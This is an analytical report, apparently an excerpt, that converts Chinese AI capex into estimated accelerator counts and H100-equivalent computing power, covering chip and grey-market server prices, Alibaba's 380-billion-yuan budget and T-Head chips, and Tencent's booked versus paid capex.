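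Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, publishes enough data to calculate an average chip price. Epoch AI divided the revenue of Cambricon's data-centre division by the number of Siyuan 590 chips it sold, and got an average of 46,560 yuan per chip for 2024 and 58,760 yuan for 2025. The division also sells complete servers, so these averages may include some server costs. Epoch AI suggests that ByteDance, which probably accounted for about 79% of Cambricon's revenue in 2024, had negotiated a steep discount. The average price rose by 26% in 2025, when Cambricon gained four new large customers.

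Cambricon's next chip, the 690, has no reliable price yet. Reuters' sources said that Cambricon had raised its quotes by 20% to 30% in two months, but they didn't give a price. Cambricon replied that it had issued no notice of an increase and told investors not to believe market rumours, according to Sina's *单卡最高超25万，华为AI芯片大涨价！* (2026).

ByteDance still seems to get good terms from smaller suppliers. Liu (2026) reported that it bought tens of thousands of processors from the Shanghai company Iluvatar CoreX at a favourable price. An estimate based on market prices may therefore undercount ByteDance's chips.

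Baidu's Kunlun chips have no reliable market price, but their rated speed limits what a buyer who cares only about computing power should pay. ChinaTalk's totals imply 0.13 H100e per Kunlun chip, so one would have to cost about 15,000 yuan to match the computing power per yuan of the 910C at the start of 2026.

### Restricted servers on the grey market

Nvidia's most powerful chips reach mainland China only through smugglers, and their prices have risen sharply. In April 2026 a server with eight B300 chips cost about 7 million yuan, up from 4 million in late 2025, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. That is 875,000 yuan per chip, nearly twice the US price. By July Nvidia's own B300 system cost more than 8 million yuan, and the price of servers with the six-year-old A100 had risen from about 200,000 yuan to as much as 600,000, according to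 Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*.

These prices probably have little effect on the largest companies' capex. The Standard reports that many Chinese technology companies avoid keeping Nvidia hardware on their books because they fear US sanctions. Some companies that can't afford the new prices are considering renting B300 servers, at up to 190,000 yuan a month each. Three years' rent at that rate is roughly the purchase price, and none of it counts as the tenant's capex.

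### The cost of computing power

The table divides each chip's price by its H100e rating and lists the cheapest per H100e first. Most ratings come from ChinaTalk's totals. Epoch AI rates the Ascend 950 series at roughly half the H100's performance. The B300 is assumed to equal the B200, at 2.5 H100e. Dollar prices are converted at 7.2 yuan to the dollar for 2024 and 7.0 for 2026, and prices per H100e are rounded.

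| Chip | Date and kind of price | Source | Yuan per chip | H100e per chip | Yuan per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | Start of 2026, card | Reuters | 90,000 | 0.77 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950PR | Start of 2026, card | Reuters | 60,000 | 0.5 | 120,000 |
| AMD MI308X | 2024, working price for card | Based on Epoch AI | 86,000 | 0.66 | 130,000 |
| Ascend 910C | September 2026, card | Reuters | 110,000 | 0.77 | 140,000 |
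| Ascend 950PR | September 2026, card | Reuters | 80,000 | 0.5 | 160,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | January 2026, price for orders | The Standard | 189,000 | 1.0 | 190,000 |
| Cambricon 590 | 2025, average revenue per chip | Epoch AI | 58,760 | 0.26 | 230,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 2023, one-eighth of a server | Epoch AI | 250,000 | 1.0 | 250,000 |
| Ascend 910B | Early 2024, distributor's price | TechPowerUp | 120,000 | 0.34 | 350,000 |
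| Nvidia B300 | April 2026, one-eighth of a grey-market server | The Standard | 875,000 | 2.5 | 350,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | September 2026, quoted price for card | Reuters | 250,000 | 0.5 | 500,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2024, card | Epoch AI | 88,000 | 0.15 | 590,000 |

The H20 is the worst value in the table, although Chinese companies bought well over a million of them. Epoch AI similarly found that a dollar spent on H20s in 2025 bought about a third as much arithmetic as a dollar spent on H100s. Buyers accepted this partly because the H20 was the best Nvidia chip they could legally buy, and partly because its memory bandwidth, which H100e does not measure, makes it good at serving users. The 950DT is near the bottom for a similar reason, as its buyers are paying for memory. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index that compares chips for inference by memory and chip-to-chip communication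 as well as arithmetic.

The top ranking of Huawei's chips depends on using rated speeds. If the 910C achieved only 60% of its rated speed in practice while the H200 achieved all of its own, the 910C would cost about 195,000 yuan per H100e at the start of 2026, slightly more than the H200.

A company can have more chips than another but less computing power. For example, a company that spends 10 billion yuan on H20s gets about 114,000 chips, or 17,000 H100e, while one that spends the same on H200s gets about 53,000 chips, or 53,000 H100e. The gap in computing power would be much narrower if both companies used the chips only to serve users.

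This kind of uncertainty can arise within a single supplier's range. At the end of 2025, ByteDance was planning to buy more than 40 billion yuan of Ascend chips in 2026, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans to purchase $5.6 billion worth of Huawei's Ascend AI* (2025). If ByteDance spent all 40 billion yuan on cards at start-of-year prices, it could buy about 444,000 910Cs or 667,000 950PRs, either of which would provide around 340,000 H100e. At September's quoted price, the same money would buy only 160,000 950DTs, or 80,000 H100e. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at one data centre, according to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026).

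### Checking the H20 price against press reports

In April 2025 Caijing reported that ByteDance had stockpiled about 100 billion yuan ($13.7 billion) of chips. ByteDance called the report untrue. Chen, in *Tencent, Alibaba buy Nvidia GPUs from ByteDance stockpile, report says*, identifies the chips as H20s. Dividing that sum by the million H20s that Nvidia shipped in 2024 gives 100,000 yuan ($13,700) per chip, which is within the range of reported card prices. This doesn't confirm the price, because the 100 billion yuan is for one company's chips, while the million H20s went to all of Nvidia's Chinese customers.

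At $11,400 a card, 100 billion yuan would have bought ByteDance 1.2 million H20s, about 80% of the 1.5 million that ChinaTalk counts as sold in China before the April 2025 restrictions. But Omdia credits ByteDance with 230,000 Hopper chips in 2024, no more than it credits to Tencent.

At the all-in price of 170,000 yuan, the estimated stockpile falls to about 590,000 chips, or 39% of the national total. That is still a lot for one company, but possible if ByteDance bought heavily in early 2025. Caijing's figure might also include older Nvidia chips or undelivered Nvidia orders.

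Undelivered orders were large. Chen cites a press report that Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first quarter of 2025. At $11,400 each, that would be 1.4 million chips, almost as many as China had bought since the H20 went on sale. The real number was probably lower, because many of the orders were for an upgraded version with better memory, which may have cost more. Nvidia's H20 revenue in the quarter to April was only $4.6 billion, less than a third of the value of the orders, and then the US government restricted the chip.

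The card price of $11,000 to $12,000 still holds after this test because it is based on Nvidia's sales and several independent reports. But the test shows that a press figure for spending on H20s can't be assumed to refer to cards that have arrived.

### When spending rises and chip purchases don't

Chinese accelerators became more expensive in 2026 mainly because memory prices rose. The United States tightened controls on HBM exports to China in December 2024, and Chinese chipmakers have since relied increasingly on grey-market suppliers, who typically charge several times what buyers elsewhere pay, according to Reuters. A company could buy about 111,000 Ascend 910C cards for 10 billion yuan at the start of the year but only about 91,000 in September, because the price per card had risen 22%. Memory may stay expensive for a while. TrendForce reports that the Chinese memory maker CXMT has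 started producing modern HBM only on a small scale and plans a large expansion in 2027.

The ordinary memory in servers is also in short supply. Memory prices have risen five- to seven-fold since the start of 2025, according to a market-research estimate relayed by CCPIT, China's trade-promotion council, in an article about phones. Server memory prices may have risen by a different amount, but even a small part of the bill can become a large one at such rates. If ordinary memory made up 10,000 of the 170,000 yuan all-in price and then cost six times as much, the total would rise to 220,000 yuan, and the same budget would buy 23% fewer accelerators.

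A company can also spend more on conventional servers, which AI services need to store data, run software and handle users' requests. These servers count toward the same capex figure. If AI equipment falls from 55% of capex to 50% because a company buys more conventional servers, its accelerator purchases fall by 9% at unchanged prices. An analyst who still assumes 55% will miss the change.

Converting capex into dollars creates a similar illusion when exchange rates change. The conversions in Chen's and Reuters' articles imply about 7.3 yuan to the dollar in April 2025 and 6.7 in September 2026. Capex of 100 billion yuan was worth $13.7 billion at the first rate and $14.9 billion at the second. The extra $1.2 billion buys no additional Huawei chips, because Huawei charges in yuan. The stronger yuan does lower the cost of chips priced in dollars, since $27,000 fell from about 197,000 yuan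 to 181,000.

### The shift to Chinese chips

In a Bloomberg Intelligence survey published in July 2026, Chinese executives said that 30% of their AI accelerator budgets went to domestic products, and that they expected the share to be 46% over the following 12 months. 80% of them also reported total infrastructure spending above budget, mostly because of AI projects (Gao, 2026, *Chinese companies are ditching Nvidia’s advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers*).

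The survey covered 60 executives at software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies, so its averages may not fit the biggest buyers. ByteDance, for example, planned to increase its Ascend purchases from almost nothing in 2025 to 40 billion yuan in 2026. Market-share figures also suggest a domestic share above 30%. In April The Standard put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at 55% and AMD's at 4%, which leaves about 41% for all other suppliers. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Huawei's Eric Xu, relying on the company's own data, said in the autumn that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China.

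The survey measures shares of money, so the average price per chip has to be calculated as follows, where d is the domestic share of the budget:

**average price = 1 ÷ (d ÷ domestic price + (1 − d) ÷ foreign price)**

The table applies this formula to three pairs of chips, using the card prices above. The last two columns show how purchases from the same budget change when the domestic share rises from 30% to 46%.

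| Domestic chip | Foreign chip | Average price at 30% domestic, yuan | Average price at 46% domestic, yuan | Change in chips | Change in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C at 90,000 yuan | H200 | 142,000 | 126,000 | +13% | +8% |
| 910C at 90,000 yuan | H20 | 89,000 | 89,000 | None | +29% |
| 950DT at 250,000 yuan | H200 | 204,000 | 213,000 | −4% | −12% |

A shift to Chinese chips can therefore raise the average price, lower it or leave it unchanged. A shift from the H20 to the 910C is the easiest to miss, because the two cards cost almost the same. An analyst who missed it could estimate the number of chips correctly and still underestimate the company's computing power.

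Few foreign chips reached mainland China in 2026, so Huawei's cards are the best basis for pricing purchases there that year. If the server and networking cost as much per chip as they did for the H20, the all-in price at the start of the year was about 140,000 yuan for a 950PR and 170,000 yuan for a 910C. By September, these prices had risen to about 160,000 and 190,000 yuan, and more expensive server memory would raise them further.

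## Alibaba: the 380-billion-yuan budget

Alibaba reports its capex every quarter and has announced a multi-year budget, so it is the easiest of the three Chinese companies to apply the formula to. On 24 February 2025, Alibaba told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it would invest at least 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) in AI and cloud infrastructure within three years. On its website, Alibaba (2025) said this was more than it had spent on AI and cloud computing in the previous ten years.

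### What the budget covers

"Infrastructure" clearly includes servers, networking, data-centre buildings and their power supply. The announcement gives no start date or yearly amounts, and it doesn't divide the money between accelerators and everything else, or between China and other countries. EHangzhou's *Alibaba to invest 53 billion USD in cloud, AI infrastructure* (2025), a notice from Alibaba's home city, describes the purpose as "cloud and AI hardware infrastructure". That would rule out software and engineers' salaries, but the word "hardware" does not appear in Alibaba's stock exchange filing. It is also unclear whether the budget covers rent, because a leased data centre is infrastructure by any ordinary reading, yet most of its rent stays out of capex.

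The budget does not include spending to win shoppers. MarketBeat's *Alibaba Group Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, from August 2025, lists 50 billion yuan of "consumption investments" as a separate commitment.

For a while, Alibaba's managers suggested that the budget would grow. On the November 2025 earnings call they said that 380 billion yuan might be "on the low side", though they also complained of supply constraints (MarketBeat, 2025). In September 2026 the chief executive, Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming), said that Alibaba and its partners would invest more in AI infrastructure, and set a target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity worldwide by 2032 (澎湃新闻, *阿里CEO吴泳铭：计划训练5万亿至10万亿参数新模型，2032年阿里云数据中心规模将超20GW*, 2026). Neither statement included a new sum in yuan, and the gigawatt target is hard to convert into one, partly because the partners would provide some of the money.

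### What Alibaba has spent

Alibaba's capex rose from 86 billion yuan in the year to March 2025 to 126 billion in the year to March 2026, according to *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026) by BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies. Alibaba spent almost as much in the next six months. Its *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) reports 67.7 billion yuan for April to June, and 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026) gives 50.5 billion for July to September. The figure for the quarter in which Alibaba announced the budget comes from an AI-generated digest of Liu and Guan (2025), in *In-Depth*.

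| Period | Capex, billion yuan |
|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 24.6 |
| April–June 2025 | 38.7 |
| July–September 2025 | 31.5 |
| October 2025–March 2026 (by subtraction) | 55.8 |
| April–June 2026 | 67.7 |
| July–September 2026 | 50.5 |
| **April 2025–September 2026** | **244** |

The share of the budget this represents depends on when the three years began. April 2025 is the natural choice because Alibaba's financial year starts in April, but Reuters' *Alibaba profit falls 75% after ramping up AI infrastructure spending* (2026) dates the plan to 2026–29.

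| Assumed start | Capex to September 2026, billion yuan | Fraction of 380 billion |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 269 | 71% |
| April 2025 | 244 | 64% |
| April 2026 | 118 | 31% |

The best evidence that the plan began in April 2025 is in the Reuters article itself. It reported that Wu said in August 2026 that Alibaba had already spent half of the 380 billion yuan. Capex from April 2025 to June 2026 came to 194 billion yuan, or 51% of the budget. If the plan had begun in April 2026, Alibaba would have spent only 18% of the budget by then. The dates 2026–29 may be a garbled version of Alibaba's fiscal years, since the company calls the year to March 2026 fiscal 2026.

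### Company-wide capex and the budget

Alibaba's capex includes spending on warehouses and stores for its retail and logistics businesses, which the budget for cloud and AI infrastructure does not cover. The budget, in turn, could include leases or other costs that are not recorded as capex.

In practice, Alibaba seems to treat AI and cloud spending as nearly the same thing as total capex. Wu's "half" is correct only if he was counting almost all of the group's capex. In November 2025, Alibaba said it had put about 120 billion yuan of capex into AI and cloud infrastructure over four quarters. Total capex for the last three of those quarters was 95 billion yuan, which leaves 25 billion for the earliest one, an ordinary amount for a quarter at that time. Alibaba may even have originally set the budget by comparison with its past total capex. According to the digest of Liu and Guan's article,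 Alibaba's capex for 2015 to 2024 was about 376 billion yuan, just under the 380 billion it announced.

Office campuses are a negligible part of Alibaba's capex. The company leaves out their land and construction costs when it calculates free cash flow, and in the June 2026 quarter this removed only 18 million yuan from capex of 67.7 billion. The rest still includes warehouses and shops. An analyst can reasonably compare total capex with the budget, as long as the share assumed to go to chips allows for some retail spending.

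### From yuan to chips

The calculation below uses the chip shares and all-in prices from the previous two sections. The central case takes a chip share of 55% and a price of 170,000 yuan, which is roughly what both an Nvidia H20 in 2024 and a Huawei Ascend 910C at the start of 2026 cost with their share of the server and networking. For the 244 billion yuan spent so far:

**244 billion × 55% = 134 billion yuan of AI equipment**

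**134 billion ÷ 170,000 = about 790,000 accelerators**

The low case uses a chip share of 40% and the 910C's September 2026 price of 190,000 yuan. The high case uses 75% and 140,000 yuan, the price of an Ascend 950PR at the start of the year. All three cases assume that Alibaba spent everything in mainland China. Each tenth of the equipment money spent abroad would reduce the mainland count by a tenth.

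| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip share | 40% | 55% | 75% |
| All-in price, yuan | 190,000 | 170,000 | 140,000 |
| Chips from the 244 billion spent | 510,000 | 790,000 | 1.31 million |
| Chips from the whole 380 billion | 800,000 | 1.23 million | 2.04 million |

The bottom row includes the chips in the row above it, so adding the two would count those chips twice. Alibaba's warehouses and shops are a reason to lean towards the lower half of the range. A chip share of 50%, for example, would give about 720,000 chips so far.

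These figures cover only purchases, while holdings also include the chips Alibaba already owned in April 2025. At the central share and price, the preceding year's capex of 86 billion yuan would have bought another 280,000 chips, bringing the total to about 1.07 million before counting older chips or subtracting retired ones. The digest of Liu and Guan's article puts Alibaba's Nvidia chips in 2024 at just over 23,000, which is hard to believe because even at 170,000 yuan each, they would have cost about 4 billion yuan, less than 5% of one year's capex.

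Converting to H100e requires an assumption about which chips Alibaba bought, because no source gives the mix. For 170,000 yuan, Alibaba could get 0.15 H100e by buying an H20 or 0.77 H100e by buying a 910C. The low case below assumes that every chip was as slow as an H20, and the high case assumes that every chip was a 910C. The central case assumes that Alibaba split its money equally between the two speeds, for an average of 0.46 H100e per 170,000 yuan.

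| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip share | 40% | 55% | 75% |
| H100e per chip | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| H100e from the 244 billion spent | 86,000 | 360,000 | 830,000 |
| H100e from the whole 380 billion | 130,000 | 570,000 | 1.29 million |

The high and low estimates differ by a factor of almost ten for computing power, but only about 2.5 for the number of chips. To show why, the next table starts from the central case for the money already spent and changes one input at a time.

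| Input changed | Number of chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Chip share, from 40% to 75% | 570,000–1.08 million | 260,000–500,000 |
| All-in price, from 190,000 to 140,000 yuan | 710,000–960,000 | 320,000–440,000 |
| Type of chip, from all H20-speed to all 910C | 790,000 | 120,000–610,000 |

The chip share affects the chip count most, about twice as much as the price does. For computing power, the type of chip matters more than either. An analyst with time to research only one input should therefore find out which type of chips Alibaba bought, unless they only need the number of chips.

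The central mix is a guess. Legal H20 sales stopped at about the time the eighteen months began, so most of the slower chips would have to be late H20 deliveries or Chinese designs. Alibaba's own design is the most important Chinese one for the company.

### Chips that Alibaba makes for itself

Alibaba's subsidiary T-Head, founded in 2018, designs accelerators under the name Zhenwu, as well as ordinary processors and chips for storage and networking. According to AIX财经's *平头哥独立上市，阿里图什么？* (2026), Alibaba said in March 2026 that T-Head had delivered 470,000 of its AI chips by February, and in May that the total had reached 560,000 by April. The estimate of 470,000 is therefore Alibaba's own count of all T-Head's AI chip deliveries by February, whether to Alibaba or to other customers. It doesn't show how many of those chips Alibaba kept, or how many belonged to each generation.

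*平头哥单独赴港IPO，阿里要分拆出千亿巨头？* (朝阳资本论, 2026) reports that the market-research firm IDC put T-Head's shipments for the first half of 2026 at 133,000. This suggests a slower pace than Alibaba's two totals, which imply 90,000 in about two months and would leave only 43,000 for the other four months of the half-year. Deliveries may have been uneven, IDC and Alibaba may count shipments differently, or Alibaba's two figures may not cover quite the same products.

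Dividing Alibaba's capex by market chip prices undercounts its chips because Alibaba doesn't pay a market price for the ones it designs itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that T-Head pays 25,000 yuan to have a chip manufactured, packaged and fitted with memory, then charges Alibaba's cloud division 35,000. T-Head records 35,000 yuan of revenue, but the internal sale cancels out in the group's accounts, and the chip enters capex at about 25,000 yuan. The designers' salaries are mostly counted as research expenses. A similar chip bought from an outside supplier for 50,000 yuan would add twice as much to capex. The undercount will therefore grow as T-Head's share of purchases rises. Consistent with this cost difference, Wu told investors in August that replacing purchased chips with Alibaba's own would raise profit margins substantially, Reuters reported.

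Two rough clues suggest that the chips are cheap, though how cheap is uncertain. According to 朝阳资本论, Alibaba's figures put the cost of a set of 16 Zhenwu 810E cards at 85% of that of a set of eight H20s. Each card would therefore cost about 43% as much as an H20, or 72,000 yuan if an H20's all-in price is 170,000 yuan. The comparison may refer to rental charges, and either way it probably includes a profit that Alibaba doesn't pay when it uses its own chips.

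The other clue is T-Head's revenue, which Wu said in March was roughly 10 billion yuan a year. Dividing this by 266,000 chips, twice IDC's half-year count, gives about 38,000 yuan per bare chip. The faster pace implied by Alibaba's totals would give 19,000 yuan. Both figures are too high to the extent that T-Head's revenue includes other products. Even the higher one is below the 46,560 yuan that Cambricon earned per chip in 2024.

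If 400,000 of the chips Alibaba installed over the eighteen months were T-Head's, at 72,000 yuan each, they would have cost 29 billion yuan. With the remaining 105 billion yuan of the equipment budget, Alibaba would have bought 620,000 other chips at 170,000 yuan each. This would raise the central estimate from 790,000 chips to 1.02 million.

Computing power would barely change, because the 810E is slow. Alibaba Cloud published a test in which a server with 16 810Es trained a self-driving model at 3.223 samples a second, against 1.904 for a server with eight H20s. Each 810E was therefore about 0.85 times as fast as an H20. With eight servers of each kind, the ratio fell to 0.56. Multiplying these ratios by the H20's 0.15 H100e gives roughly 0.08 to 0.13 for the 810E, though a single training test is a poor substitute for a rated speed. At 0.1 H100e each, 400,000 T-Head chips amount to 40,000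 H100e. If they replace H20-speed chips in the central case, the total rises from about 360,000 to 380,000 H100e. On the same assumption, all 470,000 chips that T-Head had shipped by February amount to less than 50,000 H100e. Newer generations will change this, as T-Head says that the V900, due in early 2027, is three times as fast as its current chip, the M890.

### Sold, rented or kept

Not every T-Head chip belongs in Alibaba's holdings. What counts is who owns it after it leaves T-Head.

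| What happens to the chip | In Alibaba's capex? | In Alibaba's holdings? |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba installs it and trains its own models on it | Yes, near cost | Yes |
| Alibaba installs it and rents it to a customer | Yes, near cost | Yes |
| Alibaba sells it, alone or inside a server | Normally no | No |

Wu said in March that outside customers used more than 60% of the T-Head chips at Alibaba Cloud. These customers rent the chips, so Alibaba still owns them. Moonshot AI, for instance, serves its Kimi K3 model from T-Head chips in Alibaba's cloud.

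Alibaba sells some equipment outright. Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth* reports that its cloud revenue from outside customers grew by 64% in the September 2026 quarter, or by 67% for recurring revenue, which excludes sales of "compute equipment solutions". Equipment sales were therefore growing more slowly than the rest, but their size can't be worked out from the two growth rates. A company normally records servers it buys or builds for resale as inventory, so these sales should not affect the capex calculation. They do matter if T-Head's 470,000 is used as a count of what Alibaba owns. 朝阳资本论 reports that Alibaba's public cloud had more than 100,000 Zhenwu cards in service. The rest of the 470,000 could be running Alibaba's own models, sitting in clusters dedicated to one customer, or working in data centres that Alibaba doesn't own.

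For the same reason, it is wrong to add 470,000 to a chip count derived from capex. Alibaba's capex already includes the cost of the chips it kept, so the addition would count them twice. It is better to subtract the cost of T-Head's chips from the equipment budget before pricing the remainder, as in the example above.

T-Head may soon disclose how much of its revenue comes from Alibaba. It applied in September to list its shares in Hong Kong, and AIX财经 expects the prospectus to include that figure. 财新网's *阿里拆分芯片子公司平头哥独立上市 年化营收规模达百亿元级别* (2026) also lists dealings between the two companies as an open question for investors. T-Head will remain a subsidiary after the listing, so the group will continue to record its chips in capex at close to cost.

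### Why capex jumped in 2026

Capex in the June 2026 quarter was 75% higher than a year earlier. Alibaba gave three reasons: fluctuations in the timing of purchases, more CPUs (ordinary processors) to serve AI agents, and higher prices for a broad range of chip components. None of these implies that Alibaba bought more accelerators. For the September quarter, when capex rose by 60%, Alibaba repeated all three but listed a new reason first, a faster expansion of computing capacity.

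Buying more CPUs lowers the chip share, and more expensive components raise the all-in price. With the central inputs of a 55% chip share and an all-in price of 170,000 yuan, Alibaba bought about 125,000 accelerators in the June quarter of 2025. If the share had fallen to 50% and the price had risen to 190,000 yuan by the June quarter of 2026, it would have bought about 178,000 in that quarter. That is a 42% increase, a little over half the percentage increase in spending.

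Alibaba's balance sheet suggests that it paid for some equipment before it arrived. The book value of its property and equipment rose by 29.8 billion yuan during the June quarter, after about 11.8 billion of depreciation, so it must have added roughly 41.6 billion of new assets. It paid out 67.7 billion. Much of the 26 billion difference was probably prepayment for equipment, since the balance-sheet line that includes long-term prepayments grew by 24.4 billion. If so, about a tenth of the 244 billion yuan had gone to equipment that Alibaba could not yet use in June, although some of it may have arrived since.

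### Why a budget is weaker evidence than spending

On 19 November 2026, two months after announcing the 20-gigawatt target, Wu told investors that Alibaba might have to lower it. He said that computing policy had changed greatly around the world and that a first assessment suggested the overall investment plan could shrink too, according to 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. He also said that new export controls would affect Alibaba's products in 2027. He expected cloud revenue to grow by 30% to 45% that year, after 53% growth in the latest quarter.

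The possible cuts seem to concern the years after the three-year budget ends. In the same call, Wu said 2027 and the first half of 2028 would be Alibaba's heaviest period of investment, as T-Head's suppliers increase production. 钛媒体's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调* adds that Alibaba will invest more actively in Chinese computing hardware and its supply chain. 财新网's *阿里受芯片管制下调短期云业务增速预期 即时零售明显减亏* (2026) reports that the company expects most of its new AI computing power after 2027 to come from T-Head and plans to spend heavily on expanding production. Some of that money could pay for manufacturing capacity instead of finished chips. A chip share based on ordinary cloud companies would then be too high for Alibaba, at least until the new capacity began producing chips.

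Within a year, Alibaba's managers had called the budget too low, promised to expand investment and warned of cuts, but these statements did not change what the company had already spent. The original announcement is a similarly weak guide to spending, because it is labelled forward-looking and Alibaba disclaims any duty to update it except where the law requires. Companies also have reasons to announce large round numbers. EHangzhou notes that Alibaba published this one a week after China's leaders had met the heads of private companies. Capex, by contrast, is recorded in the cash-flow statement, and Alibaba has had to fund it. Its free cash flow was minus 44.7 billion yuan in the June quarter and minus 34.5 billion in the September quarter, and in August it raised HK$80 billion by selling new shares, mainly to pay for AI infrastructure.

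A company that intends to spend its whole budget may still be unable to buy the chips it planned on. Alibaba announced the 380 billion yuan seven weeks before the United States restricted the H20, so any estimate that converted the sum into H20s that February relied on a chip that Alibaba could soon no longer order.

The budget is also a poor guide to the next eighteen months. If the three years end in March 2028, Alibaba has 136 billion yuan left, enough for about 440,000 chips at the central share and price. But it has recently been spending about 59 billion yuan a quarter, and at that rate it will pass 380 billion around the end of April 2027, eleven months early. Six quarters at that rate would cost 354 billion yuan and buy about 1.15 million chips. Alibaba announced that it would spend "at least" 380 billion yuan, and it probably will, so the figure is better read as a minimum than as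 a forecast.

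## Tencent: booked spending, payments and prepayments

Tencent reports both the capex it booked and the capex it paid for each quarter. Its last two quarterly reports also disclose large prepayments for computing, which it keeps separate from its capex payments. In the third quarter of 2026, it booked 81.4 billion yuan of capex, paid 65.1 billion yuan for capex and prepaid 86.0 billion yuan for computing. An analyst who adds the prepayments to the capex payments will count nearly twice as many chips as one who uses the booked figure, even if both assume the same share of spending on chips and the same price per chip.

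### What Tencent counts as capex

Tencent's *Announcement of the Results* (2026), which covers the second quarter, defines capex as mainly investment in IT infrastructure, data centres, land-use rights, offices and intellectual property. IT infrastructure includes computer equipment, components and software. Companies in China buy land-use rights instead of land. Intellectual property excludes films, music and other media content, and Tencent reports payments for that content separately.

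Tencent's balance sheet suggests that most of its recent spending went on equipment, although the definition is broad. In the first half of 2026, the value of its land-use rights fell from 22.3 billion to 22.0 billion yuan, and construction in progress fell from 9.7 billion to 7.1 billion. Property, plant and equipment, which includes servers, grew from 149.9 billion to 198.9 billion. If Tencent had been buying sites and starting many new buildings, the first two figures would have risen. Its chip share is therefore probably in the upper half of the 40–75% range.

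It is unlikely to be far above that range. Tencent's physical assets grew by about 64 billion yuan in the half-year, with 17.9 billion of depreciation added back. That is 76% of the 84.7 billion in spending it booked. Software and intellectual property account for some of the rest, and retired equipment and exchange-rate changes may have offset some additions. The 64 billion also includes ordinary servers.

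### The record since 2024

The table shows booked capex in billions of yuan.

| Year | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 14.3 | 8.7 | 17.1 | 36.6 | 76.7 |
| 2025 | 27.5 | 19.1 | 13.0 | 19.6 | 79.2 |
| 2026 | 31.9 | 52.8 | 81.4 | | 166.2 (nine months) |

The figures for the second and third quarters of 2024 are calculated from the growth rates that Tencent (2025) and Tencent's *Solid Revenue Growth with Continued Operating Leverage* gave a year later. The figure for the first quarter of 2024 is the annual total minus the other three quarters. Zacks, an investment-research firm, gives the figure for the last quarter of 2025.

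Tencent's capital expenditure was almost the same in 2024 and 2025, but the quarterly figures in those two years ranged from 8.7 billion to 36.6 billion yuan. Quarterly spending then rose more than sixfold between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, and its share of revenue rose from 7% to 39%. Forecasters had expected 55.4 billion yuan for the third quarter of 2026, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500% 国产算力链迎战略机遇期* (2026), and Tencent booked 47% more.

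### Why Tencent spent so little in 2025

The fall to 13.0 billion yuan may reflect difficulty buying GPUs rather than a loss of interest in AI. Tencent could easily have spent more, since it generated 58.5 billion yuan of free cash flow that quarter and ended it with 102.4 billion of net cash. Morningstar's *Tencent Earnings* mentions constraints on its GPU purchases. Spending had also dropped in each quarter since the end of 2024, and the United States had restricted the H20 in April.

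On the November 2025 earnings call, Tencent's managers said that capex for the year would be below their earlier guidance but above the 2024 level, and that the company had enough GPUs for the moment, as Wallstreetcn's *Tencent conference call* (2025) reported. Tiger Brokers' *TENCENT Expects 2025 Capex Below Guidance, Sufficient GPU Reserves* adds that the GPUs were enough for Tencent's internal needs, but revenue from outside cloud customers faced some limits. Tencent was apparently serving its own products first and had too few chips left to rent out.

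Weaker demand may still explain part of the fall, since Tencent had booked 64 billion yuan in the six months to March 2025 and could wait before buying more. But Tencent's later guidance suggests that scarcity was the main reason. After the first quarter of 2026, it expected AI capex to rise substantially in the second half of the year as more Chinese-designed accelerators became available, according to Quartr's *Tencent (700) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026).

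Enflame, one of those domestic suppliers, designs data-centre AI chips. Tencent is its largest shareholder and accounted for 77.58% of its direct sales in 2025, 东方财富网 reported.

At the central chip share of 55% and all-in price of 170,000 yuan, 13.0 billion yuan buys about 42,000 accelerators. But scarcity probably lowered the chip share that quarter, and a 40% share would reduce the count to about 31,000.

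### Booked against paid

Tencent normally books a server before it pays for it. In the third quarter of 2025, it booked 13.0 billion yuan of capital expenditure and paid 20 billion. Tiger Brokers reported that managers attributed the difference to the timing of server costs and said suppliers typically gave them 60 days to pay. Much of the 20 billion was therefore for equipment Tencent had booked the previous quarter.

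A simple model can test this explanation. If Tencent books equipment evenly through a quarter and pays 60 days later, it pays for a third of its bookings in the same quarter and for the other two-thirds in the next:

**payments = ⅓ × this quarter's bookings + ⅔ × last quarter's bookings**

The next table compares the model with Tencent's actual payments, in billions of yuan. The payment figures come from Game Industry Library for the second quarter of 2025, Tiger Brokers for the third, Yicai Global's *Tencent’s First-Quarter Profit Jumps 21% as Capex Tops USD4.4 Billion* for the first quarter of 2026, and Tencent's own results for the last two quarters.

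| Quarter | Booked | Paid | Payments predicted by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 19.1 | 22.9 | 24.7 |
| Q3 2025 | 13.0 | 20.0 | 17.1 |
| Q1 2026 | 31.9 | 37.0 | 23.7 |
| Q2 2026 | 52.8 | 59.3 | 38.9 |
| Q3 2026 | 81.4 | 65.1 | 62.3 |
| **Five quarters** | **198.2** | **204.3** | **166.7** |

The model's predictions are good for 2025 and for the latest quarter but far too low for the first half of 2026. Tencent must have paid its suppliers faster than usual in those six months or paid deposits on equipment it had not yet received, either of which would make sense in a seller's market.

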